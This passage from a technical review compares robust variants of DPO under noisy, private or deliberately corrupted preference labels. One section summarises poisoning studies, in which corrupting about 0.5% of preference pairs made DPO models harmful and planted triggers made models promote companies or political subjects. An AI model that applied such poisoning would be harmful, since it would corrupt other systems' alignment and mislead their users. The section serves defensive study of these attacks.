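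Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, clipping each pair's gradient and adding noise at the weak setting of ε = 16. The average margin on test pairs was 0.01 and accuracy was 55%, compared with 0.39 and 64% for ordinary DPO. Changing the clipping threshold from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. Since the noise grows in proportion to the threshold, this suggests that the noise caused most of the decline.

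Their alternative, PrivDPO, protects only the label, assuming that the prompt and responses are public. Reversing a label changes the pair's signed gradient weight by 1, from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − 1, so PrivDPO adds randomness to that one number instead of to the whole gradient. At ε = 1 and a margin of 0, the weight is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 otherwise. Its average is 0.5, as in DPO.

PrivDPO therefore hides a label without reducing its average influence, so a flipped pair pushes the model in the wrong direction as strongly, on average, as it would under DPO. The noise that hides one pair is also too small to hide a group. The random part of a single weight has a standard deviation of 0.96, about twice the signal of 0.5, but for thirty aligned pairs the total signal is 15 and the standard deviation is only 5.3.

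PrivDPO worked much better than adding noise to the whole gradient. At ε = 1, its average margin was 0.32 and its accuracy was 63.6%. Jiang and colleagues also tried the simplest way to protect labels, flipping 27% of them at random before training. Accuracy fell only to 60.3%, but the margin fell to 0.11. This fits the shared-margin argument that flips weaken a preference long before they reverse it.

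Random flipping becomes impractical when it has to protect all of a person's labels at once. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that protecting all n of a person's labels at privacy level ε requires a level of ε/n for each label. At ε = 8 and 50 labels per person, this means flipping 46% of the labels. By the averaging argument, a developer would need about 157 times as much data to compensate for the flipping.

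Zhang and colleagues instead average each user's gradients, discard the users whose averages are far from most of the others, and add noise to the rest. The noise can be smaller if the remaining averages are close together. They used this method to train a reward model for summarisation, with 50 pairs from each of 1,800 users. At ε = 8, the resulting language model beat the model it started from in 63% of comparisons, but at ε = 3 it won only 39%.

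It is unclear how well this would work with real contributors. Chua and colleagues calculated that an earlier version of the method would add less noise than ordinary clipping by user only if the distance between users' gradients was within about a tenth of the clipping limit. In their datasets of emails and book summaries, that distance was about as large as the limit.

None of these experiments applied a group limit to DPO with noisy labels. Jiang and colleagues used DPO but limited the influence of single pairs, while Zhang and colleagues limited the influence of users but trained a reward model. The benefit of a group limit for DPO is therefore a prediction from the gradient formula and from results on other kinds of training.

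### When someone corrupts the data on purpose

A small group of pairs matters most when someone corrupts it deliberately. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a preference dataset an attacker would have to corrupt to make DPO models harmful under particular conditions. In the most efficient setting, 0.5% of the pairs (about 212 of 42,537) was enough. After the model had trained for five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its responses at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 4% of the pairs corrupted, the rating was 4.2. Flipping labels without any other change, which they tested on 25% and 50% of the pairs, was far less efficient.

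The shared-margin calculation explains why the gap is so wide. If 0.5% of labels are wrong and all pairs share one margin, the margin settles at 5.3, which still implies a 99.5% preference for the better response. But if the corrupted pairs are the only ones that cover a situation, their labels agree with one another and no other pairs oppose them.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models and found that the same share of corrupted data affected them very differently. When 3% of the pairs were corrupted to make models mention certain companies or political subjects, the average success rate ranged from under 1% to 82%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. For Llama-3-8B, each additional percentage point of corrupted data made the model name one company about four times as often.

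Fu and colleagues also compared training methods on Llama-2-7B, using corruption meant to make responses worse under a particular condition. They scored each attack by how far a reward model's rating fell when the condition was present, so a lower score means the training method resisted the attack better.

| Method | Attack score |
|---|---|
| IPO | 22.7 |
| SimPO | 27.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 |
| rDPO | 28.6 |
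| DPO | 30.0 |

IPO resisted the corruption best. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to its protection against overfitting, which is consistent with IPO's fixed target for the margin. But when the condition was absent, corruption changed IPO's behaviour more than DPO's, so some of the damage may have spread to ordinary prompts instead of disappearing.

They describe rDPO as more vulnerable even though it is meant to handle noise. It was more vulnerable than IPO but did slightly better than DPO on average, and all these figures come from one model. rDPO adds the same constant to every pair's weight, including those in a group with consistent bad labels, so the lack of a clear benefit is unsurprising.

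A limit on each contributor would help if one account had supplied all 212 pairs, but not if 212 accounts had supplied one each. Its value therefore depends on how well a developer can verify that contributors are separate people.

### Raising a group's weight, or taking a median

Group-robust training treats a dissenting group in the opposite way. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) adapts DPO to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss. Training gives more weight to groups with a high cumulative loss, so a group gains influence when its labels conflict with the majority's.

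In the earlier example, ninety correct pairs and ten flipped ones share one margin, s, and DPO settles at s = 2.2. If eighteen annotators each supplied five of the correct labels and a nineteenth supplied all ten flipped ones, minimising the worst annotator's loss gives a margin of 0, because any other margin raises the loss for either the nineteenth annotator or the other eighteen. If training instead limits each annotator's total weight to 1, the nineteenth contributes 1 and the others together contribute 90σ(−s). These balance at a margin of ln 89, or about 4.5.

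If the ten labels are mistakes, the limit on annotators improves on DPO, while group-robust training lets one person's labels cancel those of eighteen others. If the dissenter speaks for a tenth of the users, DPO's margin of 2.2 matches the population, and the limit makes the model too confident. If a bad answer would also harm those users most, group-robust training's margin near 0 may be the fairest of the three. Where the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to, the model can learn a separate margin for each group and avoid the conflict.

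Taking a median reduces an outlier's influence more than limiting each value does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers annotators who misreport their preferences to steer the model. It proposes estimating a reward function from each person's labels, then taking the median of the estimates. Suppose five annotators' labels imply weights on answer length of −8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean is −1.16 and the median is 0.5. If the first annotator exaggerates to −80, the mean falls to −15.6 but the median remains 0.5. Clipping each weight to between −1 and 1 before averaging gives 0.24 in both cases, so the outlier keeps some influence but gains nothing by exaggerating further.

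The median is resistant because it ignores how strongly people feel. In the recipe example, where 70% of users slightly prefer the tidier answer and 30% need the allergy warnings, the median user prefers the tidier one, however serious the allergies are. The paper proves that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable, since in the worst case any method that gives annotators no reason to lie performs k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of annotators. A median also requires enough labels from each person to estimate that person's reward function.

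### Why a corrupt group and a minority can look alike

Suppose thirty labels in a batch all favour answers with allergy warnings over tidier ones. They might come from people with allergies, or from someone hired to make a competitor's recipe assistant look cluttered. If the prompts, responses and labels are identical in both cases, as they could be, the gradients are too, and no calculation on the gradients alone can tell the cases apart.

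Zhang, Lei and colleagues use an outlier filter that always keeps a user whose average gradient is close to those of at least two thirds of the users in the batch, and always drops one whose gradient is close to those of fewer than half. Between these limits it decides at random. Before filtering, the method checks that roughly four fifths of all pairings of users in the batch have similar gradients, and it halts training if they do not. If 30% of users have allergies and their gradients are far from everyone else's, at most 58% of pairings are similar, so training stops. If only 5% have allergies, about 90% of pairings can be similar. Training then continues, and the filter drops every user with allergies. It would treat a coordinated group of either size the same way.

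A developer needs information beyond the labels to tell the groups apart. They can ask annotators for their reasons, have trusted people judge a sample of the pairs, or check whether the contributors are independent.

A limit on annotators requires less of this judgement, because its effect on a minority view depends on how many people express that view. In the worked batch, one annotator supplied thirty labels, and the limit cut their combined push from 30 to 5. If thirty people had supplied one label each, no one would have exceeded the limit and the push would have stayed at 30. A minority therefore keeps its influence if enough of its members take part, but loses most of it if only one annotator can speak for them, such as the only fluent speaker of a language. A developer who knows this can set a higher limit for that person.

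## Do results with random flips hold for real preference data?

Random flips are easy to control, but annotators' mistakes have causes, such as fatigue or a liking for long answers. A remedy that works well against random flips may therefore help much less with an ordinary dataset.

### The remedies under random flips

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with six methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels mark the safer of two responses. They flipped up to 30% of the training labels, then used an automated classifier, MD-Judge, to check each model's responses to 798 prompts. Before preference training, MD-Judge rated 73.3% of the responses unsafe. The table gives the percentage rated unsafe after training, and the last column gives the share of each method's improvement that remained when 30% of the labels were flipped.

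| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 26% |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 15% |
| IPO | 61.7 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 39% |
| rDPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 49% |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 85% |

The methods that correct the loss for an assumed error rate did about as well as their formulas predict. cDPO kept less of its improvement than DPO. rDPO kept more, but its advantage at 30% flips was only 3.4 points, about 1.5 times the sampling error of the difference. The two methods that reduce the influence of contradicted pairs did far better than the rest at every flip rate.

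*PLC-DPO* describes a similar test with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. A reward model compared each model's responses with those of a DPO model trained on unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips did no net harm.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
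| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points. At 30% flips, PLC-DPO leads ROPO by four prompts and rDPO by 28. ROPO's win rate rose by ten points when the flip rate went from 10% to 20%, which is hard to explain except by chance. The table also has no row for DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it does not show whether, or how much, the weaker methods helped.

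### PORT and the weighting of tokens

Most of these methods give a pair a single weight. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, instead give each position in the two responses its own weight. PORT pools the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch and finds each token's percentile rank F, from 0 to 1. The weight for position t is

w_t = γ exp(−ρ(F_rejected,t − F_chosen,t)),

and it multiplies that position's contribution to the margin. A position counts for less when the model finds the rejected token there more probable than the chosen one, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a sign of a bad label.

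At the settings chosen for PORT, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights can only lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT never gives a position less weight than DPO does. It mostly acts like DPO with a β about one and a half times as large, with slightly more weight on some positions than others. In the search for settings, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the average log-probability gap on held-out pairs, from 0.092 to 0.309. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased it only from 0.293 to 0.309. The paper reports no run with ρ = 0, which would have shown how much the differences in weight between tokens contribute. The search also relied on correct labels for the held-out pairs, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

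The tokens that PORT compares may not correspond, either. It matches them by position, so it compares the twentieth token of one response with the twentieth of the other even if the responses have already diverged into unrelated sentences.

Zhu and colleagues derive the ideal weight by minimising an upper bound on the error that flipped labels add to the gradient. It is proportional to exp(−λη‖∇δ_t‖), where η is the pair's flip probability, δ_t is the position's term in the margin and λ sets the strength of the correction. Computing this weight requires the unknown flip probability and a separate gradient for every position, so PORT uses the rank difference as a substitute. Across 8,752 tokens the two had a correlation of 0.45, so the substitute accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

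For random flips, their guarantee of a smaller gradient error also requires the flip rate ε to exceed the average gradient weight. That weight is one half at the start of training, so the guarantee does not apply then for any flip rate below 50%. At a flip rate of 20%, it applies only once typical margins have reached about 1.4. The guarantee therefore covers the later part of training, when flipped pairs have gained a large share of the gradient.

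PORT usually performed best in the experiments. With 30% of labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, LLaMA2-7B beat its starting version in 67.6% of comparisons after PORT and 56.8% after DPO. SamS, which chooses the training pairs for each batch, reached 64.8%. These are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points. With Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS performed about the same, at 53.6% and 53.8%.

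A safety test on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues used only 100 prompts. As the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%, the number of safe responses fell from 45 to 38 for DPO and from 56 to 53 for PORT. Each count has a standard error of about five. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the responses, but its verdicts add little independent support, because wherever two results in this test have the same safety rate, their GPT-4 win rates differ by at most 0.6 points. Separate judgements of 100 responses would normally differ by much more.

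### Why the rankings do not transfer

*PLC-DPO* includes a much wider comparison without added flips, covering 57 combinations of training dataset, model and test set. It measures each method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
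| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |

PLC-DPO ranks first here too, but the other methods rank in almost exactly the reverse of their order at 30% flips. rDPO moves from last to second, and ROPO from second to last. ROPO's lowest win rate was 12.7%, for Qwen2.5-7B trained on Nectar. With ROPO, that model won 71.9% of comparisons on 80 Vicuna prompts after training on UltraFeedback, and 15.0% on the same prompts after training on Nectar.

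rDPO owes its second place entirely to HH-Golden. Without those 15 combinations its average falls to 47.1%, below DPO. There is also some doubt about which method this is, because the paper cites its rDPO baseline to a study of length bias by Ryan Park and colleagues, not to Chowdhury and colleagues. The name may therefore refer to a version of DPO that penalises length.

The ranking of methods also changes from one paper to another. With 30% of pairs flipped, cDPO gave more unsafe responses than DPO in Liu and colleagues' test. In Zhu and colleagues' test at the same flip rate, it gave more safe responses than DPO (48 against 42). Dr. DPO and rDPO were almost 34 points apart in the first test and one point apart in the second. Results also vary by model within one paper. Without added flips, rDPO did not help Pythia-2.8B but cut unsafe responses from 20.6% to 4.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and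 colleagues ran their flip experiment only on Pythia, the model on which rDPO performed worst.

Each of the three papers tests its authors' own method, and that method comes out ahead overall. This can happen without any unfairness, because authors choose the models and datasets and know their own method's settings best, while rival methods often run with settings from another paper. No experiment compares CompassDPO, PLC-DPO and PORT with one another. Zhu and colleagues list wDPO, the earlier version of CompassDPO, as a baseline but report no results for it.

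Results from a single training run are more uncertain than the number of prompts suggests. *PLC-DPO* reports training DPO with three random seeds and comparing each model with the one from the first seed. The average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%. If the first model scored 50% against itself, the other two averaged about 37%, so changing only the seed moved the result by about 13 points. The reference model was apparently a good one, which would make the paper's win rates too low, if anything. But when the seed matters this much, a single run evaluated on 80 prompts cannot rank methods that are five or ten points apart.

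The size of the gains is also in doubt because it depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model as judge of the same Vicuna responses from Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 76.9% to 61.3% and ROPO's from 71.9% to 55.0%. In Liu and colleagues' safety evaluation, MD-Judge rated 57.1% of the DPO model's responses unsafe, while a second classifier rated 19.2% unsafe. In both cases, the new method did better than DPO under either judge.

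### Where the 20 to 40% figure comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often justify high flip rates by citing the amount of error in real data. Zhu and colleagues write that 20 to 40% of the annotations in common datasets contain labelling errors, and they cite *ROPO*. But *ROPO*, which takes the figure from earlier studies, applies it to "noisy preferences", a term that can include ambiguous pairs as well as wrong labels.

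A label is an error if the annotator would have chosen differently after reading both responses carefully. Two annotators can disagree without either making an error, because they may want different things or the responses may be equally good. Disagreement is common in MultiPref, the dataset with several human judgements per pair. Annotators were unanimous on 42% of its 10,461 pairs and disagreed on another 46%. On the remaining 12%, a tie was the most frequent answer.

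These counts are consistent with very different error rates. Suppose four people judge each pair, every pair has a clear answer, and each person is wrong 20% of the time. All four then agree on 41% of pairs, close to the share in MultiPref. But the same share could arise if nobody made a mistake and people had different tastes.

Even if every disagreement is due to a mistake, the disagreement rate overstates the error rate. Two annotators who each err independently at rate e disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of pairs. A disagreement rate of 20% then implies an error rate of 11%, and 40% implies 28%.

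A rate in this range can occur without careless labelling. Gao, Alon and Metzler reached 20 to 30% by drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry formula alone.

Other estimates compare labels with a model's predictions. In the *PLC-DPO* experiments, for example, the reward model's predictions differed from 22.9% of UltraFeedback labels. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, about 16% of the labels are wrong when the model is wrong on 10% of pairs, but only about 5% when it is wrong on 20%. If the labels and the model share a bias, such as one towards long answers, they make some of the same mistakes, and the true label error rate could be higher than either figure.

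Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate of 25% for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues may likewise include many ambiguous pairs. This kind of evidence supports the claim that a sizeable share of labels are unreliable, but not that 20 to 40% are reversed, as in a flip experiment.

### Why real errors cluster

Annotators' mistakes come from how they judge, so they repeat the same mistakes across many pairs. An annotator who skims will often misjudge long answers, and one who lacks medical knowledge will tend to trust the more confident medical answer. *PLC-DPO* lists superficial cues that distort labels, including length and confident wording, as well as the biases of language models used as judges. Errors are also more common on near-ties, where a small misjudgement can reverse the label.

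Averaging over many pairs cancels unrelated errors, but it works less well when errors cluster by annotator. Suppose each annotator labels 50 pairs and any two errors by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average error is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as with independent errors, so 10,000 such pairs average out errors only about as well as 1,700 independent ones. UltraFeedback is an extreme case because its labels come from a language model's ratings. If those ratings favour a certain style, every label can carry the same bias, and collecting more of them will not cancel it.

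Errors that cluster on close pairs cause a different problem, because they are harder for a robust loss to detect. Suppose half the pairs have a true reward gap of 3, the other half have a gap of 0.5, and the model's margins match these gaps. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula will mislabel 5% of the clear pairs and 38% of the close ones, or 21% overall. The table compares this with random flips at the same overall rate.

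| | Random flips | Errors mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs mislabelled | 21% | 5% |
| Close pairs mislabelled | 21% | 38% |
| Wrong labels' share of total weight under DPO | 50% | 50% |
| The same share under Dr. DPO | 21% | 32% |

DPO gives the wrong labels half the total weight whether the errors are random flips or fall mostly on close pairs. Dr. DPO does much better against random flips, because half of them fall on clear pairs, where a wrong label has a margin of −3 and loses most of its weight. When the errors fall mostly on close pairs, a typical wrong label has a margin of −0.5, and Dr. DPO barely reduces its weight.

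### Experiments with structured errors

Zhu and colleagues' results fit this calculation. They trained ten methods on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues at a noise level of 40%, first with random flips and then with flips that were more likely when the two responses had similar rewards. DPO's win rate against the starting model was almost the same with random flips (53.4%) as with reward-dependent flips (53.5%), which agrees with Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding.

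However, all nine alternatives to DPO lost ground to it. PORT's lead shrank from 12.5 to 9.0 points, Dr. DPO's from 8.4 to 5.0 and rDPO's from 5.0 to 1.8. But with only 100 prompts, chance alone could explain a change of three or four points for any one method. The nine comparisons also share the same two DPO results, so one lucky DPO run could have produced the whole pattern.

Wrong labels are also harder to detect when they fall on hard pairs, where PLC-DPO's flip score failed. Filtering out close pairs is an exception, because it helps only when the errors fall on those pairs. A developer who tested that filter only with random flips would wrongly discard it.

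Mistakes on close pairs are fairly harmless because the model loses little by preferring the worse of two similar answers. Errors tied to a feature such as length can do more damage. Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO under Cho, Kim and Kim's length-based flips, probably because the model had learned from the labels to rank by length. These experiments suggest that random flips overstate the benefit of methods that rely on the margin, modestly when errors are more common on difficult pairs and much more when errors depend on a feature the model can learn.

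### Gains without added flips

A direct test would use a dataset in which careful relabelling had identified the real mistakes. None of the three papers has one, so the best available evidence is how the methods perform on unaltered labels. *PLC-DPO* trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, with and without added flips, and compared each method with DPO trained on the same labels. The table gives average win rates over three test sets.

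| Method | Nectar, unaltered | Nectar, 30% flipped | ORPO-mix, unaltered | ORPO-mix, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 68.7% |
| RE-PO | 46.0% | 55.1% | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| rDPO | 48.3% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 41.5% |

At 30% flips, PLC-DPO and ROPO both looked much better than DPO. On the original labels, PLC-DPO made no real difference, and ROPO was far worse than DPO on Nectar. The paper interprets PLC-DPO's results as a sign that it corrects labels only when needed, which is plausible because both datasets are comparatively clean. Still, the flip results would lead a developer with similar data to expect a benefit that did not appear on the original labels.

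The Helpful and Harmless dialogues are a better test because their labels are less reliable. PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons with DPO there, ROPO 53.1%, rDPO 52.0% and RE-PO 46.7%. If about a quarter of the labels are wrong, PLC-DPO's result should lie between its averages on Nectar at 20% and 30% random flips, which were 56.5% and 72.3%. It matches the lower one. The comparison is rough, since the datasets differ in other ways. The responses in these dialogues are also old and weak, and every method eventually made the model worse, so the results depend partly on when training stopped.

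Some large gains on unaltered data probably have little to do with wrong labels. rDPO and PLC-DPO had their largest gains on HH-Golden, which should contain few errors because its preferred responses were improved. Mistral-7B trained on it with either method beat the DPO-trained version in about 99% of comparisons on the Helpful and Harmless prompts. Correcting a few labels could hardly produce such large gains, so the two methods more likely moved the model further towards the preferred style than DPO did in the same number of steps.

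On Pythia-2.8B, CompassDPO's rate of unsafe responses was already 44 points lower than DPO's with no added flips, and 47 points lower with 30% of pairs flipped. Its lead in how often a judge found the model's response safer than the dataset's preferred one shrank from 15.7 to 13.3 points. Errors in the original labels could explain some of the initial gap, but probably not most of it, because adding many more errors should then have widened it substantially.

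CompassDPO's gains also do not rise and fall with the estimated error rates. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the helpfulness labels of the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the model beat the dataset's preferred responses 81.3% of the time with CompassDPO, 80.8% with Dr. DPO and 78.1% with DPO. With the same model, CompassDPO led DPO by 11.8 points on the safety data, and Liu and colleagues had chosen CompassDPO's settings for that kind of data.
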